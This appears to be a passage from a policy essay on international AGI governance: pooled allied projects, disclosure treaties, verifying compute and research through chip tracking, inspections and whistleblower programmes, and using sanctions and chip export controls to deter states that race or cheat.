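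An ally that left would lose its supply of new chips, and it would lose access to the model unless it had kept one of the licensed copies. The United States would have the clusters, the weights and most of the engineers, so little in the plan would stop it from continuing alone. Its allies could stop supplying chips and chipmaking equipment. Belfield regards this as serious pressure because chips go out of date within a few years and are hard to stockpile. But a government that already had AGI, or expected it within months, might not care much about next year's chips. The threat would be most useful while the partners were still deciding how to share control.

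### What pooling gains and what it risks

Both plans are meant to end the race among their members. In Gan's model, a single project has no rival to outrun and bears all of the hazard it creates, so it would slow to the pace of a common rule, which cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 6%. But this requires a real monopoly. If one equally strong rival stayed outside, the risk would be 53%, the model's figure for two competitors. Merging every Western laboratory while China continued separately would therefore achieve less than half of the possible reduction.

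Belfield thinks a joint project with China is neither feasible nor desirable, because of the danger of espionage. His allied project would rely on a long lead, which chip controls would help preserve. MacAskill would invite China to join later, or to stop frontier training in return for a share of the benefits. In either case, China would give up its own project for a minority interest in an organization where the United States held more than half the votes. The Soviet Union refused a similar arrangement in 1946, even though the international authority Baruch proposed would at least have taken the bombs away from the Americans.

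Pooling might also bring AGI closer. MacAskill wants the project to attract companies and get well ahead of rivals by paying for training runs three to ten times as large as they would otherwise be. Since the largest runs have recently been growing about fivefold a year, runs of that size would happen 8 to 17 months sooner. He accepts this, and would gladly have AGI earlier if its developers had more control over the process and could stop and start it. He thinks that even a pause of a few months during the most dangerous period could be hugely valuable.

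This is a reasonable trade if a month of safety research is worth much more near the end, when researchers can study systems close to AGI, but a bad one if the project then fails to pause. Pausing is not on MacAskill's list of major decisions, so the United States might be able to block a pause with its ordinary majority. Adopting the project's safety policy would take two-thirds of the votes, and the founders could use that policy to set conditions for stopping. They should do so before paying for the larger training runs.

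The other objection is that one project concentrates power. Belfield estimated in 2024 that his plan would reduce Western frontier projects from "perhaps four projects to perhaps one". Everyone would then depend on the same approach to training, and on the same people noticing its flaws. MacAskill, who only tentatively favours an international project, lists abuse of power, slower innovation and bad bureaucratic decisions among the disadvantages. Such decisions could themselves lead to a loss of control over the AI.

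MacAskill and Belfield reply by comparing the joint project with what might happen without it. If the realistic alternative is an AGI built by the American government alone, allies with votes or the power to withdraw add a check. MacAskill argues that each member would fear being dominated and would demand safeguards, and that the typical leader of a democracy is unlikely to want a dictatorship. Belfield points out that the Manhattan Project hid its budget from Congress, which would be much harder if several governments and companies were funding the project. Using his own judgment, Belfield also ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on five, including safety and legitimacy, second on security and last on feasibility.

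This reply is less persuasive if several regulated companies could survive. They would be racing, but none would have a monopoly, and customers, employees and rival laboratories could expose some of their mistakes. A joint project would probably tell the public less than these companies do. Belfield expects it to need protection from foreign intelligence services, with strict staff vetting and perhaps windowless, sealed offices. He also notes that secrecy contributed to Cold War panics such as the "missile gap", when Americans wrongly believed they were behind. An allied AGI project could make the same mistake about China, with fewer outsiders able to correct it.

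### A treaty that requires only disclosure

States could instead keep their own AGI projects and promise to tell each other about them. This would be closer to Bohr's approach than to Baruch's. Belfield describes most of the parts of such an arrangement, but mainly as duties that companies would owe to their own governments. He suggests in passing that something like the START treaties, under which the United States and Russia monitored each other's nuclear forces, might be another institution for AI.

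A treaty built from these parts could require members to:

- announce training runs above a set size, such as 10^26 FLOP, before they begin;
- provide a risk assessment for each of these runs, with a structured argument that it is acceptably safe;
- let auditors receive anonymized reports on how large data centres use their chips;
- share the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, leaving out details that would help someone to misuse or copy the model.

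Each state or company would retain control of what it built and could keep its methods and weights closed, but it would have to report which projects it has and what its models can do. Negotiators would have to decide whether to publish these reports, as Kokotajlo would want, or show them only to other governments.

Because members would pool nothing, they would have no shared technology to steal. A member could easily leave and keep its models and chips, though the others would notice that its reports had stopped. Training the most capable systems takes months, so a state that quit just before starting a large run would give its rivals that long to respond, compared with the twelve months that Baruch hoped for. A state that stayed in the treaty and filed false reports might give them no warning.

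Disclosure also does not reduce the reward for reaching AGI first, and news that a rival is close can lead competitors in a hostile race to take more risks. A treaty that only requires disclosure might therefore document the race without slowing it. Members would also need to agree on a response to alarming news, such as a joint pause when a test shows that a model can automate AI research.

Companies could object even to this much openness. In the 1990s the American drug industry lobbied against inspections under the treaty that bans biological weapons, because it feared losing trade secrets. A report on a model's abilities reveals less than a laboratory inspection would, but details of a training run's data or computing could still help a competitor. Negotiators would do best to begin with test results and notices of large runs.

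The leading state could also begin without a treaty, as Bohr proposed. The United States could publish this information about its own frontier projects and invite China to do the same. If China declined, the United States would have given away some knowledge of what AI can do, but not the means to build it. Baruch's offer was more guarded. The United States would share enough information during the talks for other countries to understand its proposals, but would disclose more only after the treaty was ratified.

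## Detecting hidden research and computing

A state could defeat any of these treaties by filing false reports or training a forbidden model in a secret data centre, unless the other members found out in time. Training is easier to detect than research because it takes large numbers of specialized chips, which can be traced through their manufacturers, buyers and electricity use, while an idea for a better algorithm can't be traced in these ways.

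According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors at declared data centres have to confirm that the owner is telling the truth about what the chips did, and that no chips did anything else. Inspectors also have to be satisfied that no undeclared data centres exist, which is much harder.

### Counting the chips

Inspectors could begin at the factories. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that inspectors could follow every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. If the tracking failed, governments could halt production at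 the few plants involved. This conclusion covers only technical feasibility, not commercial resistance or disputes over sovereignty.

Chips that companies have already sold are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. It placed only 15% in identified buildings, though it looked only for large sites. Of the remaining 4.5 million chips, Chinese owners hold about 1.1 million, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

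Under a treaty, owners would declare their chips, and inspectors would count them and install cameras to confirm that the chips stayed in place. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think governments could start doing this immediately if they are willing to admit inspectors. Later chips might prove their location by exchanging messages with servers at known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the server. Owners would reveal only a rough location and avoid a visit from inspectors, but this method probably requires chips that are harder to tamper with than today's.

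Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres, partly because developers are learning to spread one training run over several sites. A search would still be necessary when a treaty began, to find undeclared chips. Satellite images can reveal large data centres by their cooling equipment, and electricity records show their heavy load, which hardly changes between day and night. An H100 chip and its share of the surrounding equipment draw about a kilowatt, so a site with 100,000 of them uses about 100 megawatts.

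These signals weaken as sites get smaller, until a data centre looks like any other commercial building. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect that, as better algorithms force members to lower their limits, the search for hidden chips will fail before the rest of the system. Their estimate of what satellites can find relies on a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better.

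### How long a small cluster takes

The MIRI draft would let people keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, but chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data. At 40% efficiency, the cluster performs 16 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP a second. It would therefore take:

- about 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days, to reach 10^22 FLOP, where the draft starts to require approval;
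- about 156 million seconds, or just under five years, to reach 10^24 FLOP, where the ban begins.

MIRI's shorter times correspond to chips that run at full speed without interruption.

More chips shorten the time in proportion, so 1,000 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about a month. To enforce that limit, inspectors would have to find clusters far smaller than those frontier developers use. MacAskill's limit of 10^27 FLOP is much easier to police, since a run of that size would occupy 100,000 H100s for more than nine months. Breaking it in secret would take a tenth of the million missing chips, compared with a thousandth for the MIRI limit.

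### Checking what declared chips do

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can try to account for how the chips are used. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of everything its chips do. Inspectors check the entries and then assess whether the unexplained chip hours would be enough for a violation.

Ruling out a hidden training run requires very complete records. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. A training run of 10^24 FLOP at 40% efficiency takes about 690,000 chip-hours, just under a tenth of the total, so inspectors would have to verify more than 90% of the month's work to rule one out. At a site with 100,000 chips, they would have to verify more than 99%. Unexplained hours also add up across months, because a training run can be paused and resumed.

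Inspectors could check entries by repeating a sample of the declared work and comparing the results. They would need a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak the code, and rival governments would find that hard to agree on. Another option is to make large training runs impractical. Engineers could connect chips in groups of 128, for example, with fast links inside each group and very slow links between groups. The slow links could carry a model's answers to its users, but not the much larger flow of data that chips exchange during a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this would take only minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not have to see any code. It is among the more practical ideas for a treaty that leaves existing models in use.

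Researchers are also testing ways to recognize training from the outside. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the current flowing into an Nvidia H200 chip to check whether the chip is doing the work its owner declared. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record the data entering and leaving a cluster. The record would help inspectors check a declaration, but they would still have to decide whether the declared work was allowed.

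Scher and Thiergart doubted that power measurements alone would be reliable against a government determined to cheat. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that monitors can currently tell training from inference (running a finished model), but that the two may come to look more alike. The distinction may also matter less as developers find ways to improve a model's results by giving it more computing power while it runs.

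Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each meant to work even if the others fail. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the network between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. If, for illustration, each layer independently had a 30% chance of exposing a violation within a year, the chance that at least one of the six would expose it would be 1 − 0.7^6, or 88%. With only the three layers that rely on people, it would be 66%.

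Those three are the ones governments could set up soon, because many of the technical devices do not exist yet or nobody has seriously tried to defeat them. The illustration also overstates how well the system would work, because the layers are unlikely to be fully independent. A government that can intimidate its scientists into silence will probably also have prepared them for interviews.

### Research that needs only a few chips

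*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much computing it took to develop 36 improvements in training methods used in two open-weight model families, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents, and about half needed less than roughly 10^21 FLOP in total, which eight H100s at 40% efficiency can perform in under four days. Nobody has a reliable way to find every cluster of eight H100s.

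Barnett counted only the experiments in the papers that introduced each idea. Including failed attempts and later tests on bigger models would raise the totals, although researchers who were short of chips would also waste fewer of them. The requirements have also been growing. If the trend continued, the typical innovation of 2028 would take about 1,000 H100s, which would be easier to detect than eight. But inspectors should not count on that trend, because a treaty that made chips scarce would push researchers toward experiments that need fewer of them.

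In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) asks how governments could enforce a ban on such work anyway. Scher, who helped draft the MIRI agreement, considers three kinds of violator. A government might run a covert project with good security and perhaps its own hidden data centres. An established company such as OpenAI or DeepSeek might stray into banned research, though inspectors would know of the company and it would generally obey the law. Rogue academics and small groups might continue out of conviction, but with few resources they would probably make slow progress unless they found an entirely new approach.

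Scher lists 28 mechanisms in four groups:

| Target | Mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers; international search warrants |
| Declared organizations | 12 | AI review of code; resident auditors |
| Use of declared chips | 5 | Review of training methods; monitoring of what models are asked to do |
| Spread of dangerous models and knowledge | 3 | Better security for model weights |

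An international search warrant would let inspectors examine a suspect's property, files and computers. To guard against abuse, an international judge accepted by the host country might have to approve each warrant. Researchers usually write down their ideas and results, so a search could turn up evidence even if the experiments had left no physical trace.

An AI system could read all the code at declared organizations and alert inspectors only to possible violations, such as a new training algorithm, so that the organizations' other secrets would stay private. Inspectors would have to be sure that the system saw all the code and that nobody could fool it. Human auditors could also work on site, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's full-time inspectors have done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

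Reviewing the methods used on large monitored clusters might catch a covert group that was not on any list. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, so the group would eventually want a big cluster, both to test its discovery and to profit from it. If inspectors knew about all the big clusters, they would see the unfamiliar method when the group ran it on one. This is the best answer to Barnett's finding, because hiding the original experiment doesn't make the discovery useful. Reviews don't help if the group has its own large cluster that inspectors don't know about.

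The last group of measures is meant to keep dangerous tools from people who would misuse them. For example, companies could protect the weights of models that can do AI research. Scher includes these measures because they give other countries reason for confidence, although they prevent violations rather than detect them.

### How many people inspectors would have to watch

Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people do research relevant to frontier AI. The figure could be as low as a few thousand if it includes only technical staff at the leading companies, or as high as tens of millions if it includes every software engineer. Far fewer people may be able to lead such work. The draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It quotes David Luan, then the head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, who said he would trust fewer than 150 people to develop a frontier model with a huge computing budget. The draft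 would let inspectors interview former AI researchers and track their jobs and whereabouts.

Most people who work on frontier research would presumably stop if it became a crime, and investors would leave too. Scher informally guesses that total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If 30,000 people do this work now, that would leave the equivalent of 300 to 3,000.

Scher calls the guess speculative and says it depends on credible enforcement. The guess is most plausible for companies and academics, who would face prosecution at home. A government with a secret project would protect its researchers from the law, and a few hundred researchers with enough chips could form a serious project. So the largest reduction in effort would come from the people least likely to break the treaty.

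### When AI systems do the research

Counting researchers helps detect hidden research only while that research needs people. Leading companies are trying to automate AI research, and Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of it, perhaps all, by the time any agreement takes effect. A covert project would then need chips and a capable model but very few people, so there would be fewer potential whistleblowers and tracking scientists' careers would be of little use. An undeclared data centre would also become more dangerous, because it could run the AI systems doing the research as well as their experiments.

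Automation would make some monitoring easier. Inspectors could read everything a model wrote without most of the objections that people would raise to being monitored this way. Scher suggests automatic filters that look for forbidden research in users' requests and models' answers. AI companies already use similar filters against other kinds of misuse, so adding another subject would be simple. It would be much harder to prove to a foreign government that the filters covered every copy of every model.

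Alternatively, chips could be restricted to running models from an approved list. But evaluators cannot yet establish an upper limit on what a model can do, so they might approve one that can do AI research. Both methods also work only on chips that inspectors monitor. Governments would therefore do better to locate the chips before models can replace human researchers. After that, each missed cluster matters more, and fewer people know about it.

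### Paying insiders to come forward

Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence agencies the best means of finding covert projects. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied 30 well-known cases from 1978 to 2020. At least 90% of the whistleblowers worked for the organization they exposed, and at least 87% seemed to act at least partly for moral reasons. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, and four of the 30 received death threats.

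Beri and Baker recommend offering whistleblowers legal protection, anonymous reporting and a reward of 10% to 30% of any resulting penalty. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) already pays rewards on that scale to people who report financial crimes, and according to Scher it has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Money seems to have been a motive in only 27% of the 30 cases, but rewards were rarely on offer, so the study is weak evidence of how many more people would come forward for one.

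Paying whistleblowers a share of the penalty would work when a company breaks domestic law, but not when a state runs a secret programme, since no court is likely to fine that state. An international whistleblower office would need its own money and countries willing to take in whistleblowers. Scher suggests extending asylum to their families.

Beri and Baker could study only cases that became public, so they cannot estimate how often insiders keep quiet. Their sample suggests that exposure can be slow. At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers first reported the problem within a year of discovering it, but continuous wrongdoing with a known end date typically lasted about three years. That is a long time if, as in Fudenberg and Koh's models, a developer's willingness to hold back can depend on how soon it would learn of a rival's cheating.

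### Lessons from chemical and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives inspectors powers that an AI treaty might copy. Any member can request a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member's territory. The treaty text in FAS's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* requires at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach the country. The host must let them into the site within 108 hours of their arrival, and in the meantime it must record vehicles leaving the site.

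Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a country being inspected can protect unrelated secrets by removing papers, covering equipment and logging off computers, as long as it makes every reasonable effort to show that it is not hiding a violation. Negotiators of an AI treaty would have to rewrite this rule, because inspectors would be there to examine the computers. They would probably also want inspectors to get access faster, since a computation leaves behind nothing comparable to the traces of nerve agent that chemists can look for in soil days later.

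No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection. Stricker (2026), in *Countering Iran's Covert Chemical Weapons Program*, attributes this largely to fears that the accused state might refuse entry or retaliate by demanding needless inspections of its accuser. Stricker writes for a think tank that favours a hard line against Iran, but the same fears would apply to the United States and China, each of which has laboratories it would not want the other to enter. An AI treaty could reduce the problem by giving every member a yearly quota of short-notice inspections that it was expected to use, so that a request would be routine rather than an accusation.

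The Chemical Weapons Convention has worked well for weapons that governments admitted having. According to SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms control, inspectors finished overseeing the destruction of all declared stockpiles in 2023. But Syria, which joined in 2013 under severe pressure, left some of its weapons out of its declaration and went on using them, even though its declared programme seemed to be gone by 2016.

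Inspectors learned much more after Syria's government fell. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW, 2026) reported that its staff had visited 20 locations since March 2025 and that Syria should perhaps have declared at least two of them. A UN official quoted in Rev's *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026) told the council that more than a hundred other sites might have been involved. In September, Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reported the first destruction of chemical weapons there since 2014. This work depends on steady funding, and Koblentz (2026) reports in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that the United States has stopped paying for efforts to find and destroy chemical weapons.

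The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped draft it and then ran a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but the government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected a programme but did not learn its scale until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992. Negotiators spent much of the following decade developing a verification system, which the United States rejected in 2001.

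An insider eventually exposed the Soviet bioweapons programme, as Scher and Baker would hope, but it took well over a decade, even though far more people worked on it than a covert AI project would need. This suggests that a treaty should not rely on whistleblowers alone, especially in a country that punishes them severely and restricts travel. But an AI project would need thousands of chips that only a few companies can make, which gives inspectors a lead they did not have with biological agents.

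### How much intrusion confidence requires

Many measures that would reassure a rival would also expose secrets to it. An inspector who can read a company's training code can copy its methods, and a device that monitors traffic between chips could be used for espionage. Baker and colleagues want both sides to examine every device, and the analysis to take place in sealed equipment that reports only whether the rules have been followed. Such equipment would remove much of the conflict between protecting secrets and showing compliance, if engineers can build it and it withstands serious attacks.

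The technology for detecting hidden research and computing is not ready yet. Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often substitute for missing technology, so governments that wanted an agreement soon would have to admit more foreign inspectors than they would later. A government might reasonably accept those inspectors in a building full of chips, but it would be slower to accept them in a laboratory that also does military work.

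For ordinary people, the main danger is that governments might use a treaty as an excuse for surveillance. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to projects that use thousands of chips for months, which would leave out nearly everyone. A ban on research would have to cover much smaller projects if eight chips are enough for a useful discovery. Scher's list of methods includes monitoring software on researchers' computers, sting operations and lie detectors, though scientists have not established that polygraphs reliably identify liars. Scher warns that governments could misuse some of these methods to repress opponents or suppress legitimate research. An authoritarian government could also use a register of scientists' movements for many purposes besides AI safety.

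False alarms would cause trouble too. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, intelligence agencies wrongly concluded that the country had chemical weapons. A government that wrongly concluded another country had a secret AI project might attack a harmless data centre or restart its own project. Inspections also reduce this risk, since they give an innocent country a way to clear itself.

How closely governments must monitor AI research depends on what a treaty forbids. To enforce a ban on only the very largest training runs, they could rely mainly on chip records, visits to big data centres and protection for whistleblowers, and leave most researchers alone. But better algorithms would gradually make smaller runs dangerous, and members would then have to choose between closer surveillance and a treaty that no longer prevented dangerous runs.

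## Sanctions, chip controls and trade terms between states

A state deciding whether to break an agreement to limit its AI projects has to weigh the gain against the penalty other states would impose if they found out. Let q be the chance that they find out, F the harm from the penalty, and G the gain from cheating. Cheating leaves the state worse off on average if q × F is greater than G.

Suppose a secret training run would bring a state advantages worth $100 billion, and inspectors have a 66% chance of discovering it, as in the earlier illustration with three layers of verification. The penalty then has to exceed $152 billion. Sanctions that cost the state $200 billion a year for five years would easily deter it. They would fail, however, if the state expected the new model to give it a decisive advantage, or if it could finish the model before the sanctions hurt:

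| Situation | Gain | Penalty the state would pay | Expected penalty | Does cheating pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful advantage | $100 billion | $1,000 billion | $660 billion | No |
| Decisive advantage | $10,000 billion | $1,000 billion | $660 billion | Yes |
| Useful advantage, sanctions end at breakout | $100 billion | $50 billion | $33 billion | Yes |

In the last row, the state needs nine months to build the model, and other governments need six months to discover the project and agree on sanctions. The state is therefore under sanctions for only three months, assuming the other governments lift them once the model exists. That assumption is plausible. The United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan when they tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and had lifted most of them by late 2001, when it wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan.

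If discovery also ends the project, a penalty of $52 billion would be enough, because the state would also lose the $100 billion whenever inspectors caught it. Cutting off a project's chips therefore has an advantage over fines and tariffs, since it can stop the work rather than only make it more expensive.

### Racing out of fear and racing out of hope

The gain from racing depends partly on what a state expects its rival to do. In Tan's example where AGI is worth 2, a developer whose rival is about to deploy expects −1.7 if it deploys too and −2 if it waits, so it gains only 0.3 by deploying. A penalty of more than 0.3 on everyone who deployed would make waiting the better choice whatever the rival did. With a 66% chance of detection, the penalty would have to be about 0.45, less than half the cost of building the AGI.

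If AGI is worth 20, a developer gains 7.5 by deploying when its rival deploys and 13 when its rival waits, so a penalty would have to reach about 20 to deter it in both cases. A modest penalty can stop a race between states that mainly fear each other, but not one between states that each expect to gain a lot from winning.

A penalty for racing only works if it applies to both states. If only one faces it, the other can still deploy AGI, and the penalized state has as much to fear as before.

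### Penalties for racing and penalties on a rival

A penalty for racing applies to any state that exceeds an agreed limit, and it ends when the state complies. Belfield's proposed chip agreement would work this way, since any country could buy advanced chips once inspectors had certified its safeguards. Existing chip controls mostly target particular countries because they are rivals.

The United States has tightened its controls on chip sales to China since October 2022, though unevenly. Chinese companies could still rent American chips in other countries' data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November, is meant to close that gap. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides a large amount of computing to companies headquartered in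 China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Officials decide on licences case by case.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is about 760 H100s. At 40% efficiency, that many chips could perform 10^24 FLOP in 38 days but would take ten years to perform 10^26, the size of the largest training runs in 2025. The threshold applies to a single data centre or a group of linked ones, so the obvious way to avoid it is to rent smaller amounts from several unconnected centres, though that would make it awkward to train one large model.

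Exporters also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials think the chips are likely to reach unauthorised users. Companies based in the United States are exempt from this requirement if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or new licence rules.

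The rule leaves American developers free to train models as fast as they like. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) describes the wider ban on selling the best chips to China as meant to keep an American edge. An earlier rule shows the same priority. In January 2026 the Federal Register (2026) published conditions for licensed chip sales to China, including a cap on shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the number shipped to users in the United States. Because the cap rises with American shipments, it restricts China's supply relative to America's without limiting how fast both countries go.

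Holding back a rival may do little to reduce either side's hurry. In Gan's model, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. If the same figure applied to two states that were level, an extra month's lead would raise a state's chance of winning by 1.9 percentage points. If chip controls then set one state back by six months, the leader's chance of winning would rise from 50% to 61%, but gaining another month would still add about 1.8 points for either side. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes a big difference to who wins, and chip controls do not change how much difference a lead makes.

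Chip controls could still reduce the danger by forcing a competitor out of the race, which lowers the risk in Gan's model, or by giving a careful leader time for safety work. They also create the export offices, customer checks and legal powers that a treaty could later use to penalize racing.

### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed its own export controls. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI, to the country's control list. It would ban exports of core technology from large models trained on the most sensitive national data, and from AI agents that serve defence, core government work or critical information systems. It would also ban exports of some AI chip design methods.

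AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would impose controls on Chinese companies that deploy a model containing restricted technology overseas, but not if foreigners used the model through a programming interface. The draft would also exempt technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases.

Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* describes the revision as routine and not directed at any country. The revision would not penalize racing, since Chinese developers could still go as fast as before at home. If anything, it probably encourages closed research, because a method that stays unpublished and inside China raises no export problem. PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) notes that the proposal came while the two governments were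 making progress in talks on AI safety. This kind of economic rivalry therefore does not seem to rule out cooperation.

### The forecast delay at Moonshot

Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, usually releases a major model every six months. The company expects that interval to grow to a year or more if the American rule cuts off all of its overseas computing, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

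This forecast comes from unnamed sources and was published a week after the rule took effect, when existing data centres still had most of their 90 days to obtain licences. Nobody has yet observed the predicted delay. Fewer releases also would not necessarily mean slower progress, since a company could make a larger improvement each time.

It would also be hard to tell how much of any delay the chip rule had caused. Z.AI, another Chinese developer, missed its planned November release of its next flagship model. One source blamed this partly on American companies' better defences against distillation, and thought the chip rule might push the release into 2027. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* also describes Chinese developers facing both pressures at once. Meanwhile, Z.AI released a smaller model that it says matches models about three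 to four times its size. If that is right, developers short of chips may be turning to more efficient methods, which would weaken any limit on computing.

Even a confirmed delay would show only that one follower had slowed down. Judging whether chip controls reduce racing would require knowing whether American developers used the extra time to be more careful, and there is no evidence on that so far.

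Chip controls are also less dependable as a penalty if governments trade them away, because a state that expects to bargain its way out has less reason to fear them. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*, in November 2025 the United States suspended a rule that extended its export restrictions to companies owned by firms already on its blacklists. In exchange, China suspended controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for electronics and weapons. The episode also shows that China can answer American controls with painful ones of its own.

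### States that stay outside an agreement

Holdouts are a problem for any agreement to limit AI, because one reckless project could cancel the benefit of everyone else's restraint. In a defence of its draft treaty, MIRI describes some less obvious harms. Members have to pay to monitor holdouts. A member could secretly move research to a holdout's territory, and a few emigrating researchers could give the holdout's projects a large boost. The holdout's companies could also undercut competitors bound by the treaty, and those competitors would then lobby their own governments not to join.

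MIRI wants treaty members to deny chips to countries that stay out of the treaty and to ban imports of those countries' AI services. Researchers who moved to one of those countries to continue forbidden work might face arrest. Countries that joined would get access to supervised computing for uses such as medicine, and richer members would pay much of the cost of monitoring.

The chip ban is the strongest of these measures. If the United States, China and their close allies all took part, MIRI thinks no outside country could make the most advanced chips, and a holdout's existing chips would gradually wear out or become obsolete. This is convincing for most countries, but it does not help if the holdout is the United States or China.

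MIRI also concedes that holdouts could make up for missing chips with better algorithms, but it expects this to take many years, which may be optimistic. A holdout with a thousandth of the computing used at the old frontier would need algorithms a thousand times more efficient to match it. That would take three years at Epoch AI's central estimate of tenfold improvement a year, about six at threefold, and nearly fifteen at Gundlach's rate of 1.6. An isolated country with few chips would probably progress more slowly than the whole industry has, so three years is too short, but members could not assume they had decades.

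### The Montreal Protocol

When members of an agreement threaten to close their markets to outsiders, the threat grows stronger as more countries join. Suppose a country gains $20 billion a year by staying outside but would lose $100 billion a year if all its trading partners closed their markets to it. It does better to join once members account for more than a fifth of its trade.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, relied partly on trade restrictions. It took effect in 1989, after countries responsible for at least two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals had joined. From 1990, members had to ban imports of the main controlled chemicals from countries outside the agreement, and from 1993 they could not export them to those countries. The restrictions later covered products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators.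 They penalized conduct rather than non-membership, since a country that had not joined could avoid them by showing that it complied anyway.

Every member of the United Nations had joined the Montreal Protocol by 2009. The economist Scott Barrett has argued that the protocol's trade restrictions were essential to this because they removed the advantage of staying outside. But their effect is hard to separate from that of financial aid. In 1990 members agreed to set up a fund to help poorer countries convert their factories, and China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992.

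An AI agreement would be harder to enforce by these means. Manufacturers had, or soon developed, substitutes for most of the banned chemicals, and the largest manufacturers could profit by selling them. No safe substitute would give a government everything it hopes for from AGI. If staying outside the agreement were worth $200 billion a year to the country in the example, it would not join even if every market closed to it.

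Treaty members could ban a holdout's AI services much more easily than the goods it made with AI. Customs officers could check whether a refrigerator contained a banned chemical, but not whether an engineer had used a forbidden model to design it.

There was also time to correct violations of the Montreal Protocol. From about 2013, factories in eastern China made CFC-11, a banned chemical. Scientists reported the unexpected emissions in 2018, and emissions fell sharply soon afterwards. The violation delayed the ozone layer's recovery a little. Five years of undetected AGI research, however, could do harm that later enforcement couldn't repair.

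### Sanctions against nuclear programmes

Nuclear sanctions look ineffective if one counts only the countries that were sanctioned. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The UN imposed its heaviest sanctions after that test, and the country has kept its weapons. MIRI cites North Korea as an example of how the world can respond to a state that defies a ban, but the same sequence would be a failure with AGI, because the penalty would come after the state had built it.

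These cases leave out the countries that never started a nuclear weapons programme. The political scientist Nicholas Miller argued in 2014 that American sanctions policy has been more successful than it looks, because since the late 1970s it has deterred countries that depended on the United States from seeking nuclear weapons. The states that went ahead and were sanctioned were mostly those with less to lose. South Korea and Taiwan, which both relied on the United States for defence, gave up weapons work under American pressure.

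For AI, this suggests making the threat early and directing it at countries that need American or Chinese chips, markets or protection. A medium-sized country with one ambitious laboratory would have a lot to lose. The United States and China depend much less on other countries, and are also the most likely to build AGI first.

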